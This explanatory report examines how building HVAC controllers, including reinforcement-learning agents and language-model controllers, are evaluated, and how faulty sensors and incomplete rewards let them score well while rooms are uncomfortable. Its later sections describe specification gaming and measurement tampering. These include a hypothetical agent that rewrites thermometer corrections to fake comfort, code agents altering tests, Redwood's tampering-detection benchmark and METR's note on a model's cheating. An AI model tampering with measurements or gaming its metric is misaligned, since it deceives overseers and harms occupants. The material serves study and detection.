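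Whoever builds the model chooses the baseline year and whether to adjust for the number of people in the building. Several choices may be defensible but give different estimates of the saving. Even an honest vendor may end up with a flattering estimate if it looks hard for mistakes when the saving seems low and stops looking when it seems about right.

Guideline 14, ASHRAE's guide to measuring energy savings, has a formula for the uncertainty that comes from the model's scatter. For monthly data it is

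uncertainty as a share of the saving = *t* × 1.26 × *CV* × √[(*n* + 2) / (*n* × *m*)] / *F*

where

- *n* and *m* are the numbers of months before and after the change
- *CV* is the model's typical monthly error, divided by average monthly energy use
- *F* is the saving as a fraction of baseline energy
- *t* is a multiplier that depends on the confidence level and is about 1.81 here for 90%
- 1.26 is an empirical correction.

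For example, with 12 months of data before and after and a model error of 5%, the uncertainty in Foley's 4.3% saving would be about ±3.6 percentage points, or 83% of the saving. The true saving could then be between 0.7% and 7.9%. With only six months of data afterwards, the margin would be ±5.0 points, more than the saving itself. GSA's findings don't include the model's error or the number of months, so Foley's real margin may be wider or narrower.

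A model can also meet an accepted accuracy standard and still be too rough to measure a saving of this size. Pachuta and colleagues cite a Guideline 14 limit of 15% for error in this type of model. At that limit, the margin in the example would be ±10.7 points. Hourly data usually help, but errors in neighbouring hours tend to be alike, so a year of hourly readings contains much less information than 8,760 independent readings would.

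### Why 2021 was an awkward baseline

The formula accounts for random scatter but not for an unusual baseline period, and 2021 was unusual for federal buildings. In March 2020, GSA told its non-essential staff to work from home. Pachuta and colleagues report that GSA also had its buildings run their air-handling units for two extra hours before and after occupancy to flush out airborne particles. Some tenant agencies asked for the units to run around the clock. In the four buildings of the earlier trial, attendance fell below 20% of normal.

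If Foley was still following these rules in 2021, its baseline included extra fan hours that later ended for reasons unrelated to the software. In the earlier trial's model of a Dallas office building, fans used about 6% of the site's energy. At that share, lengthening a 12-hour day to 16 hours would raise fan energy by a third, or about 2% of the site total, before counting the heating and cooling of the extra air. As a rough estimate, a return to normal hours could then account for nearly half of a 4.3% saving.

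The return of staff would have had the opposite effect, because more people, lights and computers increase a building's energy use and can hide a real saving. The software's true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 4.3%, and we can't tell which without the building's hours and attendance in both periods.

Lin, Casillas and colleagues (2023) avoided a comparison of this kind in *Performance Evaluation of an Occupancy-Based HVAC Control System in an Office Building*. They studied a 12-storey building in Washington, DC, where attendance fell to 5% of normal just as the technology was introduced. They decided that 2019 energy use was no longer a valid baseline for 2020 and 2021, so they calibrated a simulation to the 2019 bills and estimated a 6.1% saving in a full building. The simulation avoids the attendance problem, but nobody had yet observed the software achieving that saving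 in a full building.

Alternating between the software and the old controls every few days at Foley would have meant the evaluators didn't have to choose a baseline year. It would also have let them compare complaints and room temperatures under the two systems.

### The earlier trial in four buildings

GSA had reason to expect a good result at Foley. The earlier trial covered a courthouse in Austin, office buildings in Dallas and Washington, and a combined office and laboratory building in College Park, Maryland. The software set start times for the air handlers and lowered duct pressure at midday and at the end of the day as people left. After the trial, Kevin Powell, who directs the GSA centre that tests building technology, called it "probably the best implementation of machine learning we've seen" in an interview for Bisnow's *Federal Researchers Find Machine Learning in Building Energy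 Systems Is the Future*.

The trial produced much less evidence than this praise suggests. Pandemic rules prevented the software from shortening fan hours for most of the trial, so the researchers estimated the savings with models instead of measuring them. They calibrated the models to 2019 data, then used the vendor's calculations of when its software would have started the fans and reduced the pressure. The estimated savings were 5.1% of site energy in Dallas, 11% in Austin and 8% of fan energy in College Park.

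The Austin figures are inconsistent. Multiplying the building's measured energy intensity before the trial by its floor area gives about 21,300 gigajoules a year, but the baseline model's figure was 34,461, or 62% more. The same calculation for Dallas agrees with its model to within 1%, so the mismatch is specific to Austin. The energy results also show a saving of 3,974 gigajoules in Austin, while the electricity and gas savings in the cost calculation add up to only about 2,000. Depending on which figures are right, Austin may have saved about 6%, 9% or 12%.

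Pachuta and colleagues credit Prescriptive Data for the picture of the Austin model, which suggests that the vendor helped build the model. That is a good reason to have someone with no stake in the result check a model's total against the energy bill. The vendor's involvement is not evidence of bias, and the smaller saving in the cost calculation makes the software look worse.

By 2026, GSA's account no longer mentioned the uncertainty. The Foley findings say the software "achieved energy savings" in the earlier trial, without mentioning that these savings were modelled. They also present Foley's 4% as consistent with previous results, but agreement with an estimate that relied on the vendor's calculations adds little confidence.

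GSA reported that peak-demand predictions were within 5% of measured demand in all four buildings. The test compared average predicted demand with average measured demand, so high and low errors could cancel. The typical daily error, measured by the *CV* defined above, was between 7% and 13%. In Dallas, 91 of 235 predictions were within 10 kilowatts of the true value. A demand charge depends on individual peaks, so the daily error matters more to the owner than the comparison of averages.

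### Outcomes missing from the objective

The Dallas model also showed how software that optimises one quantity can worsen another. The start-up algorithm saved energy by running the air handlers for fewer hours. In summer this left the walls and floors warmer in the morning, so the building needed more cooling later and its peak demand rose. The algorithm did not account for peak demand during start-up. In July, August and September it even increased the combined energy use of the fans and chillers, and the final recommended schedule left it out for those months.

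The researchers found this problem because they examined the peak as well as the annual total. They could have missed an equally large comfort problem, because they had dropped occupant satisfaction from the evaluation. They had sensible reasons for dropping it, since the buildings were nearly empty and the software was not controlling them consistently. One staff member said a midday reduction was badly timed because it responded to six people leaving a building that held only 30.

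In its 2022 brief, GSA nevertheless concludes that the software lets operators improve efficiency "without sacrificing occupant comfort". It also reports that the midday and end-of-day reductions ran for more than a year without operational problems. With so few people in the buildings, an absence of complaints was weak evidence, but Foley was a harder test.

In focus groups, 20 of 21 people who had used the software said they would keep using its combined display of building data, but only 10 said they would keep its automatic control. The brief reports only the first result. One participant would have accepted automatic control except in a laboratory building, where the wrong temperature or humidity could ruin an experiment.

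Other research has much the same gap. Lin and colleagues list 13 earlier studies of occupancy-based control in commercial buildings, eight of which used only simulation. Among the field tests with a stated length, the longest lasted about a month. Reported savings reached 52% for energy use in one field test and 87% for natural gas in one simulation, but short tests and simulations of idealised buildings provide little evidence about whether occupants would tolerate the controls for a year.

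### The case for the software

The evaluators argue that Foley was a successful proof of concept. The software predicted demand, worked with a real building automation system under federal security rules and carried out every simulated utility event, and energy use was lower while it ran. Its displays also showed that some pumps were running too much, as they had been before the trial. Joshua Banis, the GSA programme manager, expects refinements to improve later installations.

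Foley was a difficult site for the trial. Its energy intensity was 45% below the average that Pachuta and colleagues give for GSA buildings, so there was less energy to save. Court proceedings restricted when and where the team could test. GSA concludes that courtrooms need conditions too strict for this technology and recommends further trials in buildings with more flexible requirements and longer hours.

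This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. GSA had chosen Foley, after another site became unavailable, partly because the building's non-critical loads allowed changes to setpoints and schedules. The earlier trial had also included a courthouse, and GSA did not conclude then that courtrooms were unsuitable. If the next building is also uncomfortable, evaluators could too easily blame the building again. They could prevent this by agreeing in advance which temperatures and humidity levels would count as a failure.

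The trial showed convincingly that software can predict a peak and make a building reduce its load, but not that it can do this while keeping occupants comfortable. GSA comes close to accepting this when it recommends up to a year of commissioning across seasons, a better balance between cost, comfort and energy, and keeping a person involved in control decisions.

GSA has tested that last arrangement too. Its *Operator in the Loop Grid-Interactive Efficient Building* (2025) describes software that predicts peak demand and the resulting charges. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *GEB Operator-in-the-loop* covers the same trial, which used a Logical Buildings product and ran from July 2021 to November 2022. The software sent recommendations to the building's staff, who had to carry them out because it had no supervisory control.

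An operator who knows that a long hearing is under way can refuse to slow the fans, even if no sensor detects the hearing and the software's objectives don't account for it. But manual control takes labour. One participant in the four-building trial liked the automatic end-of-day reduction because doing it by hand would require "a person in the seat at the right time". A sensible compromise would be to let the software make small changes within fixed limits for temperature, humidity and airflow, and require an operator's approval for anything further.

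GSA also recommends on-site energy storage. A battery can reduce the power a courthouse draws from the grid during a peak without changing the air in the courtrooms.

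## A learning controller scored by its own sensors

At the Foley courthouse, people wrote the sequence of steps that cut the load, so an engineer could work out beforehand how it would affect a room. In reinforcement learning, software works out the steps instead. The learning part of the controller, called the agent, tries actions and gradually settles on those that earn the most reward over time, so it earns nothing for protecting an outcome that the reward formula omits.

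### State, action and reward

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues trained agents to heat and cool eight simulated zones modelled on houses at a research site in Ben Guerir, Morocco. Every ten minutes, the agent receives a state and chooses an action.

- The state is a list of 84 numbers. They include the time, the weather, the power the equipment is using, and each zone's temperature, humidity and number of occupants.
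- The action is a list of 16 setpoints. Each zone gets one for heating, between 15 and 23 °C, and one for cooling, between 23 and 30 °C.

The simulation then computes what happens over the next ten minutes, and the agent receives the reward

*r* = −*ω* × *λE* × *P* − (1 − *ω*) × *λT* × Σ*c*(*T*)

*P* is the power used for heating and cooling. *c*(*T*) is how many degrees a zone's temperature *T* is outside a comfort band of 20 to 26 °C, and Σ adds this up over the eight zones. The constants *λE* and *λT* put power and temperature on comparable scales, and *ω*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of energy use relative to comfort. The highest possible reward is zero.

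The weights set a price for discomfort. One degree outside the band in one zone costs the agent as much as

(1 − *ω*) × *λT* / (*ω* × *λE*)

units of power. If both constants are 1, power is in kilowatts and *ω* is 0.5, the price is 1 kW. An agent that can save more than that by letting one room get a degree too cold will do so.

Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same formula in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, but their *ω* is the weight on comfort, so a high value means the opposite. They also explain that most of this research takes place in simulation because earlier work found that an agent needs 20 to 50 days of training to reach an acceptable standard, which is too long to experiment in occupied rooms.

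Ziadi and colleagues compared two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, with a fixed-rule controller. These are the results for a simulated year.

| Controller | Energy, kWh | Saving | Time with any zone outside 20–26 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 8,330 | | 46.6% |
| PPO | 8,126 | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 | 27.6% | 37.8% |

The fixed rules were a weak baseline. While people are present, the rules adjust a setpoint only when a zone is more than half a degree outside the band, but the last column counts any departure, however small. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that a well-tuned conventional controller would probably narrow the gap.

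SAC's saving also came partly from one crowded room. Zone 6 has eight of the 35 occupants in 16 of the 256 square metres, so it heats up quickly. Under SAC it accumulated 10,713 degree-hours outside the band. At least one zone was outside the band for 37.8% of the year, so zone 6 was outside for no longer than that and must have averaged at least 3.2 °C beyond the band during those hours. If it was always too hot, its average temperature in those hours was above 29 °C. The reward sums over rooms regardless of how many people are in them, so the eight people in zone 6 count for no more than the three in zone 3, which is three times the size.

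### A fault that raises the reward

Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors and every room thermometer reads 2 °C too high. An agent that has learned to save energy keeps the thermometer readings at 20 °C, the bottom of the comfort band, so the rooms are actually at 18 °C. A building loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so this one loses 2/20, or 10%, less heat than it would if the rooms were at 20 °C.

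The scores below use the same weights as before, with 4 kW as the assumed power needed to keep the eight rooms at a true 20 °C.

| Case | True temperature, °C | Power, kW | Energy term | Comfort term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate thermometers | 20 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Thermometers 2 °C high, as the agent computes it | 18 | 3.6 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| The same rooms, scored by their true temperature | 18 | 3.6 | −1.8 | −8.0 | −9.8 |

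The fault improves the agent's score by a tenth, while the score the designers meant to give it becomes almost five times worse. The energy saving could be even larger, because people, appliances and sunshine supply some of the heat. If they cover a quarter of the heat loss at 20 °C, the heating supplies 15 units before the fault and 13 after it, a drop of 13%.

An ordinary thermostat with the same fault would also leave the rooms too cold, because it adjusts its output until the faulty reading matches the setpoint (closed-loop compensation). Its reported error would stay at zero, whereas the learning controller's reward rises, so an operator who watches the reward for signs of trouble sees an improvement. If the agent keeps learning after installation, the higher reward also reinforces whatever it was doing when the fault appeared.

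The direction of the error matters, and the harmful direction changes with the season.

| Season | Thermometer error | Reading the agent holds, °C | True temperature, °C | Energy use | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 °C high | 20 | 18 | Lower | Rises |
| Winter | 2 °C low | 20 | 22 | Higher | Falls |
| Summer | 2 °C high | 26 | 24 | Higher | Falls |
| Summer | 2 °C low | 26 | 28 | Lower | Rises |

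The reward rises only in the two cases that leave people outside the comfort band. An alarm on a falling reward would therefore catch the faults that waste energy and miss those that make people uncomfortable. A more cautious agent has some protection, because if it held the rooms at a reading of 23 °C in winter, the same fault would leave them at 21 °C, which is still comfortable.

A thermometer stuck at 22 °C is worse than a biased one, because the comfort penalty for that room stays at zero whatever the actual temperature. Heating the room only lowers the reward, so an agent that keeps learning would probably drift towards the lowest heating setpoint it can choose.

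Ziadi and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that an agent will keep every zone between 20 and 26 °C. They use how sharply the agent and the building respond to small changes to estimate that the next temperatures could differ from those on record by up to 0.997 °C. The guarantee holds only if this figure is less than 3 °C, half the width of the band, and every recorded temperature is at least 0.997 °C inside the band. The agent meets the first condition, but the paper reports only that the temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which doesn't establish the second.

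The agent with the guarantee is also missing from the results table. The researchers retrained PPO with *ω* at 0.01, which would make a degree count as much as 99 kW in the example, instead of 1 kW, and they don't report how much energy this version used. The proof assumes that the agent receives the true temperatures, so the 2.003 °C doesn't leave room for a thermometer error of 2 °C.

### Teaching a controller to reject bad readings

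Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, tried to protect a learning controller from faulty thermometers by adding two neural networks. One predicts the current room temperature from the previous 20 minutes of readings, weather and airflow commands. The other compares this prediction with the thermometer's reading and sends the controller whichever looks more trustworthy. The controller sets the airflow to each room every 15 minutes. Its reward combines energy cost with how many degrees the room temperature falls outside a band of 19 to 24 °C.

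The researchers tested the system in simulated buildings in Riverside, California, in August. In their first fault pattern, each thermometer had a fixed chance every minute of giving a random reading between 10 and 40 °C. These are the results for a building with four zones.

| Chance of a faulty reading | Ordinary learning controller: violation rate in worst zone | Energy cost | Fault-tolerant version: violation rate in worst zone | Energy cost |
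|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 258 | 1.6% | 259 |
| 10% | 9.3% | 246 | 1.5% | 259 |
| 40% | 30.6% | 221 | 2.6% | 302 |
| 80% | 59.6% | 188 | 4.1% | 321 |

The ordinary controller's energy cost fell by 27% as its thermometers got worse, so an owner who judged it by the bill would have seen an improvement. The fault-tolerant version kept the rooms comfortable, but its cost rose by 24%. Xu and colleagues write that the cost didn't increase much. That is fair for their single-zone building, where it rose by 8%, but not for this one.

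In the second pattern, a fault lasted up to five minutes. The fault-tolerant version cut the average violation rate by 87.5% when faults lasted one minute, but by only 70% when they lasted five, which suggests it would help less with faults that last for months. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that bias and drift account for more than a quarter of the faults in terminal boxes, yet they didn't test a constant bias. A constant bias of 2 °C would affect all 20 minutes of history as well as the current reading, so the prediction would probably match the reading even though both were wrong.

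The predictor learns by comparing its output with the true temperature, which a simulation can supply. For a new building, Xu and colleagues suggest training it on data from the first few days and assuming that the sensors are still accurate then. A thermometer that was wrong at installation would break this assumption, as it does for virtual sensors.

Later work addresses separate parts of the problem. The virtual sensors that Chahine and Noura tested in 2026 can detect a constant bias that begins after training, but they don't correct the data the controller receives. Ziadi and colleagues provide a guarantee for a learning controller, but they don't simulate sensor faults.

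### Outcomes missing from the formula

Even with perfect thermometers, a reward based on temperature and energy leaves out much of what occupants need. Ziadi and colleagues trained agents that receive humidity readings, but humidity doesn't affect the reward. A room at 25 °C scores the same at 40% relative humidity as at 80%. The simulation also omitted the moisture that people add to the air, so it couldn't have shown a room becoming damp.

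Fresh air is a more serious omission if the agent controls a damper. In an office at 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, each person gets roughly 9 litres of outdoor air a second. Warming that air from 0 to 20 °C takes about 216 W per person, or 6.5 kW for a room with 30 people. An agent with this reward could save all of that power by shutting the damper, without losing any comfort points. The agents in the Moroccan simulation can't do this because they choose only temperature setpoints.

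The designers could add a penalty for high carbon dioxide, but they would have to choose its weight, and the penalty would depend on a sensor that may read low. They could instead leave such outcomes out of the reward and set limits on them, so that no energy saving can offset breaking a limit.

### Learned cooling control in two real plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that used limits of this kind. DeepMind, Google and Trane put a learning agent in charge of two chiller plants, which make the chilled water that cools a building's air. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Compared with Trane's existing control rules, the agent saved 9% of the plant's energy at the university and 13% at the complex, according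 to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

The agent's reward was simply the negative of the plant's energy use. Every five minutes it went through these steps.

1. It generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and flow rates, all of which had to respect 59 fixed limits on the settings.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use for each combination, along with 24 measured quantities that had limits of their own.
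3. It discarded every combination that seemed likely to break one of those 24 limits. The more the networks disagreed with each other, the more cautious this step became.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried another to learn from the result.

If nothing survived the third step, control went back to Trane's rules. Luo and colleagues chose limits over penalties partly because they found it very hard to quantify how bad a small violation would be. But some combinations of limits left the agent with no permitted action, and Trane had to relax several limits during the work.

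#### Alternating the controllers

The agent and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on each day of the week every two weeks. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's decisions wouldn't affect the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

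The matching matters because differences in weather alone can look like savings. Suppose a plant draws 200 kW in mild hours and 400 kW in hot ones, whichever controller is running. If the old rules run for 40 mild hours and 60 hot ones, the plant averages 320 kW. If the agent runs for 60 mild hours and 40 hot ones, the plant averages 280 kW. The agent appears to save 12.5%, about as much as in the real trial, although it has saved nothing.

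Alternation avoids the baseline problem that weakened the Foley result, but walls and floors store heat for longer than two hours, so an agent that let a building warm slightly could leave some of the cooling to the next day's controller. The trial ran from summer into autumn, and the agent did best in cool weather with a low load, so the saving over a whole year could differ. On the other hand, Trane had tuned its own rules before the trial, which made them harder to beat.

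The evidence on comfort is weaker than the evidence on energy. The agent kept within the building managers' limits about as often as Trane's rules did, and Luo and colleagues conclude from this that occupants were as comfortable as before. But the study used the plant's own sensors to determine whether a limit had been broken. Alternating between the two controllers can't correct for a biased sensor, because both controllers use it.

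#### What the sensors got wrong

The trial's sensors had many of the faults discussed so far. Some were stuck at one value, some jumped suddenly, and some gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits. The researchers found drift by comparing two thermometer readings. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it flows into a common pipe, so the thermometers at the chiller and in the pipe should nearly agree. Sometimes they didn't, and when somebody recalibrated the chiller thermometers, their readings jumped.

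Luo and colleagues report that the agent learned to compensate for some miscalibration. This is plausible for energy use. If a thermometer reads a degree high, the agent can still learn which reading goes with the lowest power, because power is measured separately. But it can't learn to correct the error when a limit applies to the thermometer's own reading. If the limit is 7 °C and the thermometer reads a degree low, water at a true 8 °C appears to comply, and nothing in the agent's data shows otherwise.

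The trial also showed how an internal metric can mislead. An early version of the model predicted energy use well while ignoring the agent's actions, which made it useless for choosing between settings. Trane's rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the model could predict accurately from the weather and the load alone. The researchers therefore wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, the model should predict that two chillers use more power than one when the building needs about 700 kW of cooling, but less when it needs 2,800 kW. They used these tests to decide whether to deploy a new model, even when its prediction error was slightly worse.

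A few other learning controllers have run real equipment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists cooling at Google's data centres, a system for the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, and a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe in 2020. The stricter 2026 survey doesn't count the data centres unless a public primary source shows that reinforcement learning was in control, and describes the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

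### Language models as controllers

Language models have been tested much less in real buildings. Neubauer and colleagues found 15 papers that used them for HVAC control. Twelve relied entirely on simulation, and one used past data from a commercial building. The other two describe the same project, Office-in-the-Loop, in which a language model chose setpoints for an occupied office in two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. The model received heat maps of the office, sensor readings and occupants' comments, and people stayed involved in its decisions.

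The project reported energy savings of 47.9% when the language model worked alone. That is far more than the learning agent saved at the chiller plants, and a trial of seven and a half weeks in one office isn't enough to establish a saving that large. Using occupants' comments may be the more useful idea, because someone who feels cold when the thermometer reads 22 °C gives the controller information that its temperature readings don't contain. But once the controller acts on the comments, they are no longer an independent check on it, so an owner would need to survey people separately.

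Some of the other evidence is weaker than it appears. Neubauer and colleagues point out that one paper calls its test of a hospital's cooling system a field study, though its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant. In that test, the system saved 1.9% more than an expert's control policy. Other researchers use language models to simulate occupants. A controller tuned to the responses of these simulated occupants relies on a proxy for comfort that nobody has checked against real people.

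Language models can also give different recommendations on repeated runs of the same problem, so one good result is weak evidence of reliability. Written instructions don't guarantee that a model will stay within a temperature limit, and Neubauer and colleagues recommend sending a setpoint to the equipment only after it passes a check by a physics-based model. Speed is less of an obstacle, since one chiller controller took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for choosing setpoints every few minutes.

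Researchers are also combining the two approaches. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a language model that controls airflow to several zones. A model trained this way is subject to the same reward errors as any other learning agent.

### Wrong sensors, gaps in the metric and altered measurements

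A controller can score well even when room conditions are poor if it learns from an inaccurate sensor, exploits something the metric doesn't cover, or alters the measurement. A technician can often tell which of these happened by placing a reference thermometer next to the controller's own.

| Cause | Example | Reference thermometer beside the sensor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensor | A thermometer reads 2 °C high and the agent heats less | Disagrees, whichever controller is running | Recalibrate or replace the sensor |
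| Gap in the metric | The agent shuts a damper because its reward ignores fresh air | Agrees | Measure the missing outcome and add a limit |
| Altered measurement | The agent adds 5 °C to the reading in the database | Disagrees from the moment of the change | Remove the agent's access to the reading |

An agent learning from a faulty sensor responds to a wrong reading as it would to a true one. The fault comes from outside the agent and doesn't require the agent to exploit the sensor.

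Exploiting a gap is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For instance, carbon dioxide is a fair guide to air quality in an ordinary office, but a poor one where a controller works to keep it at 1,000 ppm by the easiest means available. Researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system scores well on a flawed measure without achieving what its designers wanted. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of agents that stumble on a glitch in a computer game and use it to collect points.

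Altering the measurement is a special case that Roger and colleagues call measurement tampering. The system interferes with several measurements so that they all show success when the task has failed. For example, a program that writes code might change the tests so that they pass. Suppose the agent could set a correction to each thermometer's reading as well as choose setpoints. It could turn off the heating and adjust every correction so that the reading stayed at 22 °C. Power and the comfort penalty would both be zero, giving the highest reward the formula allows, which no real improvement in control could match in winter.

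It isn't always clear whether an agent is gaming its score. If it learns to run one radiator hard because that radiator is next to the only thermometer on the floor, the reading is accurate but no longer represents the temperature in the other rooms.

No controller in the building trials and simulations described so far is reported to have altered its own measurements to raise its score, and most had no obvious means of doing so. The agent in the Trane trial could change 12 plant settings, and the simulated agents in Morocco could change only setpoints. The nearest case is the self-correcting software that Fernandez and colleagues tested in 2009, which once adjusted an accurate thermometer by 2.9 °C. That software had made a wrong diagnosis and had no reward to gain, but giving a learning agent the same permission to change readings would be dangerous.

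Xu and colleagues note that outside attackers could also send false temperatures to a controller by exploiting known weaknesses in BACnet, the protocol that many building devices use to communicate.

### Detecting measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested whether an AI model's internal workings could reveal tampering. They built four datasets in which each example has several measurements and a true answer. The simplest dataset uses short computer programs that describe a vault holding a diamond. One part of each program is written to steal the diamond and another to protect it. Three measurements check the vault for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond". In a faked success, the diamond is stolen, a hard rock left in its place passes the hardness check, and altered code makes the other two checks pass.

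The researchers divided each collection into trusted examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and untrusted ones, where they sometimes don't. They trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for a pattern inside the model that would separate real successes from fakes, without using the true answers for the untrusted examples. They scored each method by its AUC, as Chahine and Noura did for biased thermometers.

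One of the better methods relied on failed attempts at tampering. If a thief fools only two of the three checks, the measurements disagree, which is evidence of tampering. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise these cases from the model's internal activity, then used it to look for signs of tampering where all the measurements agreed.

The results varied widely by task. On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat simple alternatives. The paper is inconsistent about how good they were. Its text describes them as well short of a classifier trained on the true answers, but a summary table shows them close to it. On invented business plans in which an AI might deceive an auditor, the method based on disagreement did best but was far from perfect. On computer functions judged by a few test cases, no method had much success.

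The tampering was also artificial, because the researchers built the mismatches into the examples instead of training an AI to produce them. Cheating by AI agents has since become a practical problem for people who test them. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

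This work is useful for buildings because it shows how disagreement between measurements can serve as evidence. If an agent altered one thermometer, the reading would no longer match the other thermometers, the heating energy used or what people in the room feel. An agent that could write to the BAS database might change every reading there at once and leave no disagreement to find, but it could not change the reading on a battery-powered logger not connected to the BAS.

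## Drug storage and hospital isolation rooms, where monitoring is kept apart from control

Many pharmacies and vaccine stores already keep a battery-powered logger in the refrigerator, separate from its thermostat. Some hospitals use smoke to test the airflow at the door of an isolation room, even when the room has an electronic monitor. A wrong reading can let medicine spoil or disease spread, so people accept the extra work of a second measurement. The hospital tests have produced unusually good evidence of how often the electronic monitors are wrong.

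### A flat line on the chart

A stability chamber is a cabinet in which drug companies keep samples at a fixed temperature and humidity, often for years, to find out how fast a drug deteriorates. The results help set the drug's expiry date. *A Simple Solution for Sensor Drift* (Bull, 2006) gives the example of a chamber that should stay within 5 percentage points of 50% relative humidity. Its sensor sends 1 volt for every 10% of humidity, or 5 volts at the setpoint, and the alarm sounds below 4.5 or above 5.5 volts.

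Suppose the sensor drifts until it sends 5 volts at 48% humidity. Closed-loop compensation hides the error, as it did with the duct thermometer, and the chamber settles at 48%. The display and the chart still show 50% and the alarm stays silent, because all three use the control sensor's signal. If the error grows to 6 points, the chamber settles at 44%, outside its limits, and the chart still shows 50%. A drug that moisture damages will last longer in this chamber than it would at 50%, so the company could set an expiry date that is too late. Similarly, a refrigerator set to 5 °C whose sensor reads 6 degrees high keeps its contents at −1 °C, and freezing ruins some vaccines.

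Bull recommends a second sensor with its own monitoring system. The controller doesn't act on this sensor, so nothing pushes its reading back to 50%, and it shows the true 44%. It has to stay out of the control loop to do this. If an engineer connects both sensors to the controller and has it average them, the chamber settles at

*x* = *r* − *b*/2

where *r* is the setpoint and *b* the bias of the faulty sensor. With a 6-point bias the chamber would be at 47% and the chart would again be flat at 50%. The averaging halves the error but removes the evidence of it, unless someone also records the two readings separately.

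Calibration alone may find sensor drift too late. Bull points out that a sensor can drift out of range between calibrations, especially a humidity sensor, because its working parts must touch the air and any dust or chemicals in it. If the sensor drifted 6 points a year, the chamber in his example would leave its limits after ten months, and an annual calibration would find the fault two months later.

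Bull's explanation of the mechanism is correct, although he ran a company that made monitoring instruments and so had an interest in selling second sensors. He does not say how many faults those sensors had found.

### What the rules require

Bull wrote in 2006 that drug companies surprisingly seldom used a second sensor. The rules still leave much of the decision to them.

The European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice come closest to requiring separate monitoring for heat sterilisers. Under Annex 1, which covers sterile medicines, a steriliser should have safeguards or redundancy that can detect a faulty cycle, for example double probes "connected to independent control and monitoring systems" (quoted in HSM's *Complying with life science sterilisation control mandates*). This version of the annex took effect in August 2023, according to bioMérieux's *EU GMP Annex 1 Manufacture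 of Sterile Medicinal Products finally published*. Double probes are only an example, and they give limited independence if both sensing elements share one housing, because both can then be in the wrong place.

Under EU guidelines on distributing medicines, firms should map the temperatures in a storage area, put monitors where the extremes occur and calibrate them. US regulations on drug manufacture require suitable storage conditions and routine calibration of automatic equipment. Neither explicitly requires the monitor to have its own sensor, so firms that fit a second sensor in a storage cabinet do so largely by custom.

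The World Health Organization (WHO) gives more practical detail in WHO's *Model guidance for the storage and transport* (2011) and in 16 supplements, WHO's *Technical supplements to Model guidance for the storage and transport* (2015). These are models for countries and firms to follow and have no legal force of their own. The supplement on testing a new store includes these steps:

1. Calibrate the controllers and sensors, and test the alarms.
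2. Map the temperatures in the empty store.
3. Cut the power and record what happens.
4. Map the temperatures again with the store full.
5. Open the door, close it, and record how the temperature recovers.

Temperature mapping means spreading loggers through a store to find its hot and cold spots. It can show that an accurate sensor is in an unrepresentative place, a problem calibration can't fix. Even when the display correctly shows 5 °C at the sensor, a shelf beside the cooling coil may be close to freezing. A second map, made with stock in place, is necessary because boxes block airflow and can move the cold spot. A map also covers only the days when it was made, so one from a mild spring may not reflect conditions in August.

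Another WHO supplement describes an accuracy check that doesn't need a reference thermometer. A mixture of ice and water settles at 0 °C, so a thermometer placed in it should read zero. This helps when one contractor calibrates both the controls and the monitor. If the contractor's reference thermometer reads 1 degree high, both instruments will show 5 °C in a refrigerator that is at 4 °C, and comparing them won't reveal the error. In the ice bath, both will show 1 °C. But the bath tests only one temperature, and a sensor that is accurate at 0 °C may be wrong at 25 °C.

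The logger can fail too. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Using temperature sensors in medicines storage areas* tells pharmacies to replace the battery periodically or check its level. It also tells them to use a logger with evidence of calibration, an alarm indicator, and enough memory to record the temperature every five minutes for at least six months, which is about 52,000 readings.

WHO uses temperature loggers to monitor whether vaccine refrigerators work. A refrigerator counts as non-functional if its reported temperatures for a month cross certain thresholds, even if it is still running, and staff then look for the cause. This definition is sound because it depends on the temperature of the vaccines. But a monthly report can arrive weeks after a batch has frozen, so someone also has to check the logger between reports.

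### How an isolation room keeps air in

Tuberculosis can spread through the air, so hospitals put patients who have it in rooms where fans extract more air than they supply. This keeps the room at negative pressure, meaning slightly below the pressure in the corridor. Corridor air therefore flows in under the door and through other gaps, and contaminated air doesn't flow out.

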